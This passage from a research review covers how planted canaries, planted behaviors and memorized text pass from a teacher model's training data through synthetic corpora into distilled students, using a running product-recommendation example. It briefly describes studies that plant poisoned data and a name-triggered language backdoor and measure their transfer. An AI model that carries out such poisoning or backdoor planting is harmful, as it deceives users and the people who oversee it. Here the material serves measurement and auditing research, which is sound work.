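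Suppose the effect at the fourth size is 9 points. A line through all four results gives 13.3 points at full size, two doublings later, with a 95 percent margin of 3.2. That margin is valid only if the trend stays straight. A curve in which each doubling multiplies the effect by the same factor would also have passed the test, since it predicted 10.9 points at the fourth size. That curve gives about 25 points at full size. If the effect levels off after the fourth size, it stays near 9. So the tester has good evidence that the posts increase recommendations at full size, but only a rough idea of how much.

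With the invented noise figures from earlier, getting a standard error of 1 point requires 28 complete pipelines per arm at each size. Compute grows with the square of the size in this example, so all four sizes together use about as much compute as 2.3 full-size pipelines per arm. Spending that compute at full size would give a standard error of about 3.5 points. This would avoid extrapolation but leave too few runs to estimate the noise.

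Training replicas at several sizes doesn't necessarily make predictions more accurate. In *DataDecide*, eight methods of extrapolating from several model sizes chose datasets no better than ranking them at a single size with the same compute. For a chained claim, the main benefit of using several sizes is that the tester can see whether the effect changes with size.

### When the results justify extrapolation

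The table gives some invented patterns, again with a standard error of 1 point for each effect.

| Effects from smallest to largest replica | Reasonable conclusion about full size |
|---|---|
| 6, 6, 5, 6 points | The effect is probably similar, at around 5 or 6 points |
| 2, 4, 6, 9 points | The posts probably increase recommendations, but by an uncertain amount |
| 6, 3, 0, −3 points | The posts may well reduce recommendations |
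| 0, 0, 1, 8 points | The prediction failed, so the tester can't extrapolate |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 points | There may be no effect, or it may only appear in larger models |

The first pattern is the best basis for extrapolation, provided the effect also has the same sign at different learning rates and filtering removes similar kinds of answers at every size. In the third pattern, extrapolating from the smallest replica alone would have given the wrong sign.

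In the fourth pattern, results from the three smaller replicas predict an effect of 1.3 points in the largest one, or less than 5 after allowing for noise. The observed effect of 8 points suggests a threshold between the two largest sizes. The tester knows that the posts matter in a pipeline with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, but would need a larger pipeline to see whether the effect keeps growing.

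Zeros across the replicas count against the claim only if the replicas could have shown an effect. To check this, the tester can add a much larger amount of similar praise for another product to the small teacher's data. If the small student then recommends that product more often, the replica can at least pass on a preference of this kind, and the zeros become more informative. If it doesn't, the replica was too small to test the claim.

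## Planted canary data

Besides checking whether a small replica can pass on a preference, a tester can plant artificial records in a full-size teacher's training data and trace them through the synthetic corpus to the student. Records planted at random are called canaries, and a tester can test hundreds of them at once with one trained teacher.

### The coin flip

The tester writes, say, 1,000 canaries and flips a coin for each. Heads puts the canary into the teacher's data and tails leaves it out. The teacher trains once, writes its corpus, and a student trains on that corpus. The tester then gives every canary a score, such as the probability the student assigns to its text, and calculates

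effect = average score of included canaries − average score of excluded canaries.

Since only the coin decided which canaries went in, the two groups differ in no other systematic way, and the excluded canaries serve as a control group within the same run. Full-chain retraining needs a second teacher as its control, and the difference between two teachers is noisy. With canaries, if the teacher happens to raise the student's probabilities for all of them, the difference between the groups stays the same. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error with 500 canaries in each group is √(1/500 + 1/500) = 0.06, so a single pipeline could detect an average difference of 0.2.

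That precision applies to this one teacher, so it is still worth training a second or third with other seeds.

The calculation also assumes that canaries don't affect one another. Suppose each canary praises a different invented shop. Training on 500 of them could make the teacher more likely to recommend unfamiliar shops in general. Its student might then recommend included shops 30 percent of the time and excluded ones 20 percent, while the student of a teacher trained without canaries would recommend either kind 5 percent of the time. Comparing included with excluded shops gives a difference of 10 percentage points, although planting the whole set raised the rate for included shops by 25. Training one more teacher with no canaries would expose the problem.

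### Canaries in pretraining data

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained such teachers in *Hubble*, although they studied memorization, not distillation. They pretrained pairs of language models at two sizes, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair trained on ordinary web text, and the other trained on the same text with planted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions. They randomly assigned each planted text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

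To check for interference, they trained three more 1-billion-parameter models, each with only one family of planted texts: those relevant to copyright, to privacy, or to leaked test questions. Each model behaved like the one trained on all three families. This suggests that the families don't interfere with each other, but it doesn't test whether one biography affects another. Their results on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, suggest that texts within a family do affect each other. Models trained on some of the questions did worse on the remaining questions than models trained on none. Performance on the excluded questions was therefore an imperfect estimate of how a model without canaries would perform.

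The results also show how often a canary has to appear before it can be detected. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen included text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen excluded one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The scores are the probabilities that the largest model, trained on 500 billion tokens, assigned to the texts.

| Copies in the training data | Biographies | Passages from little-read books | Test questions |
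|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single copy is barely detectable even with direct access to the teacher, so it is very unlikely to be detectable in a student. Memorization also depends on when the planted texts appear in training. The finished 1-billion-parameter model had not memorized texts that appeared only in the first quarter. It memorized more when the texts appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. Canaries meant to imitate the forum posts should therefore appear at the same stage of training as the posts did.

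They should probably vary in wording as well. Wei and colleagues trained some models on many paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. When the number of repetitions was high, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better at supplying a person's details from the name alone. Showing a preference for a product is closer to this task than to reciting a text, because the preference has to appear in answers to new questions.

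*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also saves compute, by combining whole experiments in a single training run. The experiments cover planted poison, invented facts, leaked benchmark questions, memorization and watermarks, in versions of the open model OLMo-2 with 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Sharing a run this way again assumes little interference, here between experiments.

With open models that contain known planted texts, a tester could skip training the teachers, which is the most expensive step. Apertus, an open model from Swiss research institutions, has documented planted examples in its pretraining data. The Hubble models are also public, along with their training data and the number of copies of each text. A tester could use a Hubble pair as the teachers, have both answer the same prompts to produce the corpora, and then train only the students. The saving is considerable,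 since the whole Hubble project used about 200,000 GPU-hours. The drawback is that the tester can't choose the canaries, and the existing ones don't cover behaviors such as recommending a blender.

### From the teacher to its synthetic text

In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed measurement of what happens to canaries when a model writes text. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on either SST-2 or AG News. SST-2 has 43,296 short excerpts from film reviews, labeled positive or negative, and AG News has 120,000 news articles in four categories. The fine-tuned model then wrote a synthetic dataset of the same size from short prompts, such as a request for a sentence with a positive sentiment or a news article about sport.

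For each fine-tuned model, a coin flip decided whether each of 1,000 canaries went into the training data. In the main comparison, every included canary appeared 12 times. The researchers then tried to tell the included canaries from the excluded ones, first using the model and then using only its synthetic text.

The score based on the model was the probability it gave to the canary. Two kinds of score were based on the synthetic text. One was the canary's probability, calculated from how often each word in the text followed each other word. The other was how closely the canary resembled the 25 most similar synthetic texts, by shared words or by meaning.

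Some sentences are probable under any model, whether or not it trained on them. To correct for this, Meeus and colleagues trained four reference models, with each canary in the training data of two, and divided each canary's score by its average across the four. The coin flips alone would make the comparison fair, but the reference models remove much of the noise. They also raise the number of fine-tuning runs from one to five.

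The table gives the AUC for canaries taken from the dataset itself and for unusual ones that a language model generated.

| Dataset and canaries | From the model | From text: two-word frequencies | From text: shared words | From text: meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, ordinary | 0.911 | 0.741 | 0.602 | 0.586 |
| SST-2, unusual | 0.999 | 0.620 | 0.547 | 0.530 |
| AG News, ordinary | 0.993 | 0.676 | 0.590 | 0.565 |
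| AG News, unusual | 0.996 | 0.654 | 0.552 | 0.506 |

With about 500 canaries in each group, guessing would usually score between 0.46 and 0.54. So the two-word frequencies clearly showed traces of the canaries, while similarity of meaning showed little or no trace of the unusual ones.

The size of the loss depends on the scale used to measure it. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.911 puts the centers of the curves 1.9 standard deviations apart, and an AUC of 0.741 puts them 0.9 apart. By that rough measure, about half of the separation remained for ordinary canaries from SST-2. For those from AG News, the separation fell from 3.5 to 0.6, so less than a fifth remained.

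Meeus and colleagues instead measure the loss in repetitions. On SST-2, canaries that appeared 16 times were about as easy to detect from text as canaries that appeared twice were to detect from the model, or once if the tester tolerates few false alarms. On AG News, 16 appearances were equivalent to between one and two. A canary therefore needs 8 to 16 times as many repetitions to be as easy to detect from the text as from the model.

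### Why models memorize strange text but seldom repeat it

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Privacy researchers usually choose canaries with high perplexity, because a model can't predict them from its general knowledge of language and has to memorize them. Detection from the model improved steadily as the canaries' perplexity rose. Detection from the synthetic text improved a little at first, then declined, and was close to guessing for canaries that looked like random words.

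A model writes by continuing its prompt with likely text. A string of random words is rarely a likely way to begin a positive film review, so the model never starts the string and its memory of the rest has no effect. A prompt containing the first half would probably elicit the rest, but the prompts for a synthetic corpus don't include it.

Meeus and colleagues therefore tried canaries with an ordinary opening and an unusual ending. The model may well start a review with words similar to the opening, and what it memorized can then affect the words that follow. They kept the perplexity of the whole canary constant and varied the length of the opening. The table gives the AUC from two-word frequencies.

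| Ordinary opening | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.673 | 0.692 |
| 10 words | 0.715 | 0.646 |
| 20 words | 0.725 | 0.716 |
| 30 words | 0.760 | 0.710 |
| The whole canary | 0.741 | 0.676 |

The idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is uneven. The limited number of canaries alone gives each figure a standard error of about 0.015. On SST-2, the rise from 0.673 to 0.760 is too large for that error to explain, so an ordinary opening seems to help there. But a 30-word opening beats a completely ordinary canary by only 0.019, which could easily be chance. On AG News, the figures fall, rise and fall again. A tester could reasonably use ordinary text throughout, which also looks more like a forum post.

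The included canaries left only tiny traces in the synthetic text. A 50-word canary contains 49 pairs of neighboring words. On average, 29.6 different pairs from an included canary appeared in about 685,000 words of synthetic text, compared with 28.0 from an excluded one. For four-word sequences the averages were 4.9 and 4.1, and for eight-word sequences both were 0.1. Nobody reading the corpus would notice this difference, because it only becomes visible across hundreds of canaries. This is another reason not to rely on searching the corpus for a product's name.

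### The missing student

The experiment covers the teacher and the synthetic corpus, but it uses these detectors in place of the student model in a chained claim. A table of two-word frequencies has no pretraining, can't learn anything that spans more than two words, and doesn't answer questions.

A real student could show weaker traces of the canaries than the table of frequencies did, because it has already been trained on a lot of English and a few extra word pairs may hardly change it. It could also show stronger traces, since Jagielski and colleagues' membership tests worked better on distilled students than on the labels. Meeus and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to classify texts using the synthetic data, to check that the data were useful. Its accuracy on SST-2 was 91.5 percent, compared with 92.3 percent after training on real reviews, but they didn't test it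 for canaries. To trace the canaries through to a student, a tester would train a generative student on the synthetic text and compare its probabilities for the included and excluded canaries.

The traces may also be weaker in other pipelines, so a tester shouldn't assume that another one will reach an AUC of 0.74. In *Phantoms and Disclosures*, Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) repeated the two-word test with similar half-ordinary canaries on other datasets. When they fine-tuned a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters and had it write the text, the AUC was 0.48, 0.50 and 0.56 on three datasets. When they had a Gemini model rewrite the records, it was between 0.51 and 0.53 on six datasets. The model, the data and the way of generating text all differed from the original experiment, so it is unclear which of them lowered the AUC.

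### Planted behaviors

A planted behavior provides a less precise test than a canary. The tester plants many examples of one behavior and counts how often the student shows it. Because the test measures only one outcome, the control must be a separate pipeline without the planted examples.

The effect can be very large, as it was with the advertisements for Gibble, an invented shop. The teacher and student in those pipelines came from the same model family, but Chaudhari and colleagues also tried models from different families and behaviors that had no brand name to search for.

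| Planted behavior | Teacher → student | Teacher's rate | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising Gibble in review summaries | Qwen2-14B → Gemma2-2B | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| Advertising Gibble in review summaries | Gemma2-9B → Qwen2-7B | 55.6% | 74.6% |
| Setting children's poems in the United States | Gemma2-9B → Qwen2-7B | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Suggesting a meat dish when summarizing recipe reviews | Gemma2-9B → Qwen2-7B | 46.8% | 72.4% |

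Without the planted examples, the poem and recipe rates were at most 0.3 percent in either model. The spread between runs is not reported for these figures, so the increases from teacher to student are less certain than the transfer itself. But behaviors can clearly pass between model families through ordinary written answers. The recipe result is also fairly similar to a product preference, since the student learned to recommend a kind of thing without using a fixed phrase.

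Liang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since hardly any planted content reached their synthetic text. They summarize the rate as under 0.1 percent, but some of their detailed results are slightly higher, with a range of 0 to 1.10 percent for ordinary planted data. In one case, the planted data contained a false value for the mathematical constant e. Models trained on it gave the false value 84 or 100 percent of the time when asked, depending on the data's format, yet the value appeared in only 1.10 or 0.22 percent of their synthetic answers.

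The amount of planted data can't explain the disagreement. It made up 2 percent of the training set in Liang and colleagues' experiments, compared with 0.25 to 0.5 percent in the main experiments of Chaudhari and colleagues. The prompts explain most of it. As a first approximation,

share of the corpus with planted content = share of prompts on the topic × rate of the behavior on those prompts.

In the review-summary experiment, one of the student's ten tasks was the planted one, so a tenth of the prompts involved it. If the teacher advertises Gibble in 69 percent of its answers to those prompts, about 7 percent of the corpus, or some 350 of 5,000 answers, should contain the advertisement. At most 0.24 percent of Liang and colleagues' prompts involved a planted topic, so even a teacher that showed the behavior every time would produce only 12 such answers in 5,000. The 1.10 percent for the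 false value of e is higher than this predicts, so multiplying the two rates gives only a rough estimate. A model can produce planted content in answers to unrelated prompts, or the count of relevant prompts may have missed some.

In the case most like product X, Liang and colleagues planted statements that one technology company was the best. Even when asked directly for a recommendation, the resulting models gave the planted answer 0 or 5 percent of the time, depending on the format. The prompts weren't the only obstacle, and better ones would hardly have helped, because training on the planted statements had rarely produced the planted answer.

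They also trained a series of models, each on text written by the previous one, and measured the planted behavior directly over five generations. With ordinary planted data, the behavior declined significantly after the first generation. Chaudhari and colleagues' students, by contrast, showed more of the behavior than their teachers. An attenuation measured with canaries or planted behaviors therefore holds only for a particular set of prompts. Before training anything, the tester in the running example should count how many of the developer's prompts ask for shopping advice.

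### From canaries to forum posts

To learn something about the forum claim, the tester could make the canaries resemble the forum posts. Suppose the tester invents 40 products, each in a different category so that they don't compete, and writes 2,000 forum-style posts praising each one. The tester flips a coin for each product to decide whether its posts go into the teacher's data, and 20 products are included. After training, the teacher recommends the included products 25 percent of the time and the excluded ones 5 percent. The student's rates are 15 and 5 percent. If the student's rates have a standard deviation of 8 points between products, the standard error of the 10-point difference between included and excluded products is 8 × √(2/20) = 2.5 points.

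This result would show that praise in forum posts can pass through this teacher, these prompts and this filter, and change what the student recommends. It would also show how much the effect weakens, from 20 points in the teacher to 10 in the student. If a company had said that its filter removes all such influence, the result would refute that claim.

The effect of Product X's real forum posts could be much smaller or larger than the 10 points found with the planted posts. The planted posts are the teacher's only source on the invented products, while Product X also has 10,000 favorable reviews. Real posts also contain complaints, jokes and comparisons that a tester writing 80,000 posts would probably leave out.

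Amin and colleagues run a randomized test on natural data, without canaries. They randomly assign each real record to a training set or a held-out set, have a system generate synthetic text from the training set, and count how many rare details from each set appear in that text. With a fine-tuned Gemma model and a dataset of financial documents, 763 pieces of personal information matched, 492 from training records and 271 from held-out records. If each record was equally likely to go into either set, about 271 of the 492 would have matched even without training on those records. That leaves an excess of about 220, so counting all 492 as leakage would more than double the estimate.

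This works because each record has unique details, such as an account number, and so has its own outcome to measure. The 2,000 forum posts share a single outcome, how often the student recommends product X. If half of them were randomly included in the teacher's data, the excluded half would have no separate recommendation rate to serve as a control. Testing the forum claim therefore still requires full-chain retraining.

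## What published studies actually tested

Published experiments cover different parts of the chain from a teacher's training data to a student's behavior. The table below shows which steps the main studies carried out, including seven that are new here. *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) looked for memorized text in translation models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied how students pick up a preference from their teacher's number lists. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) studied the same phenomenon.

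The other three studies trace a student's output back to a model or a dataset. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) traced single sentences. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to identify a student's teacher. In *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of a teacher's training images in the images its student generated.

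| Study | Teacher data changed | Teacher retrained | Synthetic corpus regenerated | Student retrained | Independent reruns or repeats | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Random halves | Yes | Yes, as labels | Yes | 100 shadow models for most results | Whether a record was detectable |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | 25 or 50 planted examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Three runs | Share of answers with the planted behavior |
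| Tang and Yen | Endings of 22 scenarios reversed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Repeated with a second teacher family | How often the student avoided harm |
| Tang and colleagues | Sentences about bears deleted | Yes | Students' own text, scored by each teacher | Yes | Five teachers per version, two students per teacher | Preference for bears |
| Lee and colleagues | Korean, or multiplication and division, left out | Yes | Yes, as probabilities | Yes | Ten learning rates in the relearning test | Speed of relearning |
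| Meeus and colleagues | Canaries included by coin flip | Yes | Yes | No | Four reference models | Traces of canaries in the text |
| Borkar and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | One teacher, three students, three baselines | Exact reproduction of training text |
| Dankers and Raunak | Only in a follow-up that added fine-tuning | Only in the follow-up | Only in the follow-up | Yes | Five language pairs | Memorized translations, hallucinations |
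| Nief and colleagues | No, the trait came from a prompt | No | Yes | Yes | Six corpora in most experiments | How often the student named an animal |
| Zhao and Zhong | No, the trait came from a prompt | No | Yes | Yes | 30 traits in each of 30 conditions | Changes in the probability of all 30 traits |
| Hadley and Gultepe | No, the trait came from a prompt or steering | No | Yes | Yes | Ten seeds in one experiment | How often the student named an animal |
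| Liu and colleagues | No | No | No | Not for the tracing | Three existing students | Probability of each sentence under three models |
| Jang and colleagues | No | No | One per teacher | Yes, in one part | Two groups of 19 students | Similarity of sentence structure |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | No | No | One per teacher | Yes | Five teachers | Similarity of sentence structure |
| Li and colleagues | Random half of each dataset used | Trained once per dataset | Generated once per teacher | Trained once per method | Three datasets, two distillation methods | Distance from the student's pictures to each half |

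None of these studies did all three steps: remove naturally occurring text from a teacher's data, have the teacher write a new corpus, and measure how a student's behavior changed. Jagielski et al. and Lee et al. used natural data, but their students learned from labels or probabilities rather than from text the teacher wrote. Teachers did write new text in the experiments of Chaudhari et al. and of Tang and Yen, but the data that differed between arms were specially made.

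### Passages that only the teacher had memorized

Borkar and colleagues asked how much memorized text a student inherits from its teacher. They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia teacher on a million web passages. They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter student to match the teacher's probabilities on the same passages, and trained a baseline model of the student's size on those passages in the ordinary way. They counted a passage as memorized if a model, given the passage's first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly.

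The teacher had memorized 1,955 passages that the baseline had not. The student had memorized only 18 of them, or 0.9 percent. The experiment can't show that distillation removes 99 percent of the influence of a teacher's data.

The student was itself trained on all one million passages, so the 18 passages may not have come from the teacher. In an early experiment that continued Pythia's pretraining, a student memorized 92 passages that neither its teacher nor the baseline had memorized. That student was trained on the text five times, which may explain some of the 92.

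The count of inherited passages can also be too low. Of the 706 passages the student memorized, both the teacher and the baseline had memorized 676. Borkar and colleagues reasonably call these easy to memorize and don't count them as inherited, but the teacher's probabilities may still have helped the student learn them. Testing this would require training a teacher without those passages and distilling another student from it.

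Borkar and colleagues ran one removal test, but on the student's data. They removed the 706 passages, kept the old teacher and trained a new student, which memorized just four passages, all of them new. If that count also covers the removed passages, the teacher's memorization of them wasn't enough to pass them on, and the student had to train on them directly. In the forum example, this corresponds to removing the posts from the student's data but leaving them in the teacher's.

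The low figure also depends on the models and the denominator. The 18 inherited passages are 0.9 percent of what only the teacher had memorized, but 2.5 percent of what the student memorized. The inherited share of what the student memorized was 9 percent for Pythia on Wikipedia text, 13 percent for OLMo-2 and 27 percent for Qwen-3.

With hard distillation, the number of inherited passages rose from 18 to 50. The teacher wrote the student's corpus by continuing the first 50 tokens of every training passage, always choosing the most likely token. The memorization test works the same way, so the next 50 tokens of every passage the teacher had memorized should appear word for word in the corpus. Few developers would prompt a teacher this way, and doing so gives memorized text an unusually good chance of reaching the student. The student still did not memorize most of it.

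Which passages a model memorizes also depends heavily on its family. When models from the Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 families were trained on the same data, the sets of passages they memorized did not overlap, even though mostly the same passages were easy for each family to compress. A list of passages that survive distillation in one family therefore does not predict which will survive in another.

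The direction of a result can depend on the measure used. Borkar and colleagues found that raising the distillation temperature reduced memorization, whereas Jagielski and colleagues found that lowering it made the teacher's training records harder to detect. These findings can both be correct because it is possible to detect that a record was in the training data even when the model cannot reproduce it.

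### Why translation students memorized more

Dankers and Raunak seemingly got the opposite result. For each of five language pairs, they trained a large translation model, the teacher, on 12 to 48 million sentence pairs, then had it translate all the source sentences in that data. They trained a smaller student on the teacher's translations and a baseline of the student's size on the original ones. The student's training data included an original translation only where the teacher had reproduced it exactly, which happened for 18.4 percent of sentences on average.

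One study of translation models counted how many of the translations each model reproduced exactly were also produced after the model had read no more than three-quarters of the source sentence. The rate of this "extractive memorization" was 57 percent higher in students than in baselines. By contrast, Borkar and colleagues' student memorized 0.07 percent of passages and their baseline 0.17 percent.

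Part of the disagreement could come from the studies' different denominators. Borkar and colleagues divide by all the training passages, while Dankers and Raunak divide by the translations a model reproduced. Suppose a student reproduces 150 translations, three of them from partial sentences, and a baseline reproduces 300, four of them from partial sentences. The student's rate is higher, at 2 percent versus 1.3 percent, although the baseline has memorized more. But the denominators can't explain all of the disagreement, because the real students also reproduced 3.4 percent more of the original translations than the baselines did.

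The difference between soft and hard distillation doesn't explain it either, because Borkar and colleagues' hard-distilled student memorized 0.07 percent of passages, the same as the soft-distilled one. That leaves the task as a likely cause. A source sentence constrains its translation far more than 50 tokens of a web page constrain the next 50. The translation models also trained on many more examples. Neither paper reports the other's measure for its own models, so it is hard to say how much each difference matters.

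Neither comparison with a baseline is a removal test, because the teacher's training data stay the same in both. The student learns from the teacher's output, while the baseline learns from the original data. Suppose the distilled student recommends product X 40 percent of the time and a model of the same size trained directly on D does so 30 percent of the time. The 10-point gap is the effect of learning from a teacher instead of from the data. It does not measure how often the student would recommend X if its teacher had been trained without the forum posts, which could still be 40 percent or could be 15.

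This comparison can mislead in both directions. If a teacher's translations are more regular than the originals, a student may memorize more of everything, including sentences the teacher would have translated the same way without seeing the original. If the student and the baseline both reproduce a translation, the comparison shows no difference, even though the student could only have copied it from the teacher.

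Dankers and Raunak also estimated counterfactual memorization for the teacher's training examples, which measures how much the teacher's performance on an example depends on having trained on it. They found that students didn't reproduce the highest-scoring examples unusually often. However, every student in this comparison had a teacher that trained on the full dataset.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is a better test of a chained claim. Dankers and Raunak fine-tuned each teacher for 200 more steps on 500,000 high-quality examples, had it translate again and trained a new student. As a control, they did the same with 500,000 randomly chosen examples. Translations that got stuck repeating a phrase fell by 59 percent in the high-quality group and rose by 10 percent in the control group, with spreads across language pairs of 8 and 16 points. This is good evidence that the teacher's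 data changed the student's behavior. Extractive memorization fell by 24 percent in the high-quality group and 12 percent in the control group, but with spreads of 24 and 30 points, these results are too noisy to distinguish the groups.

### Traits that come from a prompt

Most of the 2026 experiments on subliminal learning give the teacher its trait with a system prompt, an instruction placed before each request. For example, Nief and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B that it loves cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They threw out answers that contained anything but numbers, trained a student on the rest without the instruction, and asked the student about its favorite animal.

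Some experiments test the later links, from the teacher to the corpus and from the corpus to the student, by intervening on them quite precisely. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* identifies a direction in the teacher's internal activations that carries the trait. Students trained on data from a model steered in that direction named cats about 20 times as often as the original model, and removing the direction while generating the data prevented the transfer.

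These prompted teachers did not get their trait from training data, so there is no data to remove at the first link. Hadley and Gultepe also give a reason to doubt that a prompted teacher can stand in for a trained one. They compared prompted teachers with steered teachers, whose bias came from a vector added to their activations. Both kinds of student came to prefer the animal. The students of steered teachers had also learned to imitate the added vector, with a sharp peak at the layer where the researchers had applied it, but the students of prompted teachers showed no such peak. A student can evidently pick up how its teacher got a trait as well as the trait itself. A teacher that learned its preference from training data, such as 2,000 forum posts, might pass it on in yet another way.

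In the experiments that do test the first link, researchers fine-tune a teacher to give it the trait and compare that teacher with a suitably trained control, as Tang and colleagues did with their placebo teachers.

### How much depends on the fine-tuning method

The trait-transfer results also vary greatly with how the student is trained. Most of these students were trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by keeping the original weights fixed and learning a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits how complex it can be. Full fine-tuning can change all the weights.

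The table gives the percentage of answers in which Nief and colleagues' students named their teacher's favorite animal.

| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 71.9 | 29.3 |

Transfer is strongest at an intermediate rank, but the best rank differs between animals. An experimenter who tried only rank 128 would conclude that a preference for eagles transfers easily through numbers and a preference for cats doesn't transfer at all. At some settings, students name the animal less often than the untrained model does. Training on numbers probably shifts these preferences by itself, so a student trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers would be a better control than the untrained model.

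Nief and colleagues found no transfer with full fine-tuning, and their title calls subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) partly supports them. It tests two less trivial traits: a skill at counting letters, and a backdoor that makes a model choose between French and English depending on whether a question contains a female or a male name. Both traits transferred least under full fine-tuning. The backdoor didn't transfer at any learning rate in that condition, although the students fitted the teacher's answers as well as the LoRA students did. Some conditions, including full fine-tuning in the backdoor experiment, have only one seed.

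Calling the transfer an artifact is still probably too strong. Tang and colleagues fully fine-tuned students on 10,000 number sequences. They saw no transfer at any of eight learning rates with AdamW, the usual optimizer, but some with plain stochastic gradient descent, a simpler one. They also cite two experiments in which full fine-tuning did produce transfer, one with far more data and the other with Adam and a steered teacher. They suggest that the result might depend on the teacher, the optimizer, the training settings or the amount of data, as well as on whether all the weights can change. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) trained students on 100,000 sequences, ten times as many as most of these experiments use.

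Negative results for a whole model family need the same caution. Nief and colleagues saw almost no transfer in Llama 3.1 8B, while Hadley and Gultepe got students of the same model to name the target animal almost every time. The difference could be because Hadley and Gultepe trained on 30,000 lists instead of 10,000, or because they searched for good training settings for each combination of model and teacher type.

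The system prompt also affects the results. At rank 32, Nief and colleagues' wolf students named wolves in 50.4 percent of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9 percent with an empty one. A tester who asks the shopping questions without the product's system prompt could miss a preference that appears in the finished product, so the test should use that prompt.

Nief and colleagues also found that results varied more between corpora from the same teacher than between students trained on the same corpus. The invented noise figures used earlier assumed the opposite. If product X behaves like the animals in their study, the tester should spend more of the budget on new corpora and less on extra students per corpus.

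For a claim about preferences, choosing the right measurement can be harder than choosing the training method. Zhao and Zhong checked 30 related traits instead of only the teacher's. In 678 of 900 cases, the student's probability of some other trait rose by a larger factor than its probability of the teacher's trait. One teacher's prompt gave it a preference for vermilion. Its student was about 54,000 times as likely as a control student to answer "red", but only 17 percent more likely to answer "vermilion". The first figure is so large partly because the original model nearly always answered "blue". By analogy, forum posts praising one blender might mainly increase recommendations of a better-known blender from the same brand. A tester who counted only recommendations of the praised blender would then find almost no effect.

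### Tracing a sentence or identifying a teacher

Liu and colleagues work backward from the finished student. They let it answer a question, then calculate how probable each sentence of the answer is under the teacher, the student before distillation and the student after it. Suppose the distilled student writes "I would buy product X":

- If the teacher gives the sentence a much higher probability than the original student does, it is a teacher sentence.
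- If the original student gives it a much higher probability than the teacher does, it is a student sentence.
- If both give it a similar probability but the distilled student's is quite different, usually higher, it is a boosted sentence.
- If all three probabilities are close, it is a shared sentence.

On difficult science and mathematics questions, teacher sentences and boosted sentences together made up more than 70 percent of the distilled students' output on average. This helps show what distillation changes, but the method compares three finished models, and the paper's stated aim is to trace outputs to models, not to data. A teacher trained without the forum posts might give the sentence about product X the same probability. A "teacher sentence" may also come only partly from the teacher, since a student might have learned to give direct shopping advice from the teacher and taken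 the product's name from its own pretraining.

Identifying which model taught a student is even further from testing the claim. Wadhwa and colleagues' part-of-speech method picked the correct teacher of GPT-2 students from five candidates 51 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

Jang and colleagues get better results by correcting for how much the candidate teachers resemble each other. They tested 12 public models whose developers had started from students of DeepSeek-R1 and trained them further. Their method picked R1 for all 12, with four sets of questions. They also trained students of known teachers, 19 in mathematics and 19 in conversation. When the true teacher was missing from the list of candidates, the method never accepted a wrong one.

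In these trials, which Jang and colleagues call "teacher-removed", they removed the teacher only from the list of candidate teachers. Every student had still trained on that teacher's text, so the trials were not counterfactual tests. Jang and colleagues warn that a match is not conclusive evidence of a model's training history. They also warn that further training can hide an earlier teacher, so failing to find a teacher doesn't show that none was used.

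Identifying the teacher more accurately wouldn't settle whether a student's behavior traces to its teacher's training data, because teachers trained with and without the 2,000 posts would write almost identically. Jang and colleagues report that adding models closely related to the candidate teachers sharply reduces accuracy, and Wadhwa and colleagues expect teachers that share training data to be harder to tell apart.

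### Finding a dataset behind a distilled image model

Li and colleagues tested whether a teacher's training images can be detected through its students. They split each of three image collections into random halves and trained a teacher on one half. The teacher generated 100,000 pictures, and students learned to produce similar pictures in a single step. Established methods for detecting signs that a model has memorized a particular image did better than chance on the teachers but close to chance on the students.

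By comparing whole sets of images, Li and colleagues show that distillation had not erased the influence of the training images. They measured the statistical distance from a student's pictures to the half of the data its teacher had trained on and to the half it hadn't. The student's pictures were consistently closer to the training half. Their test almost always recognized a set made up entirely of training images, and it was still right about 92 percent of the time when only 30 percent of the suspect images came from the training half.

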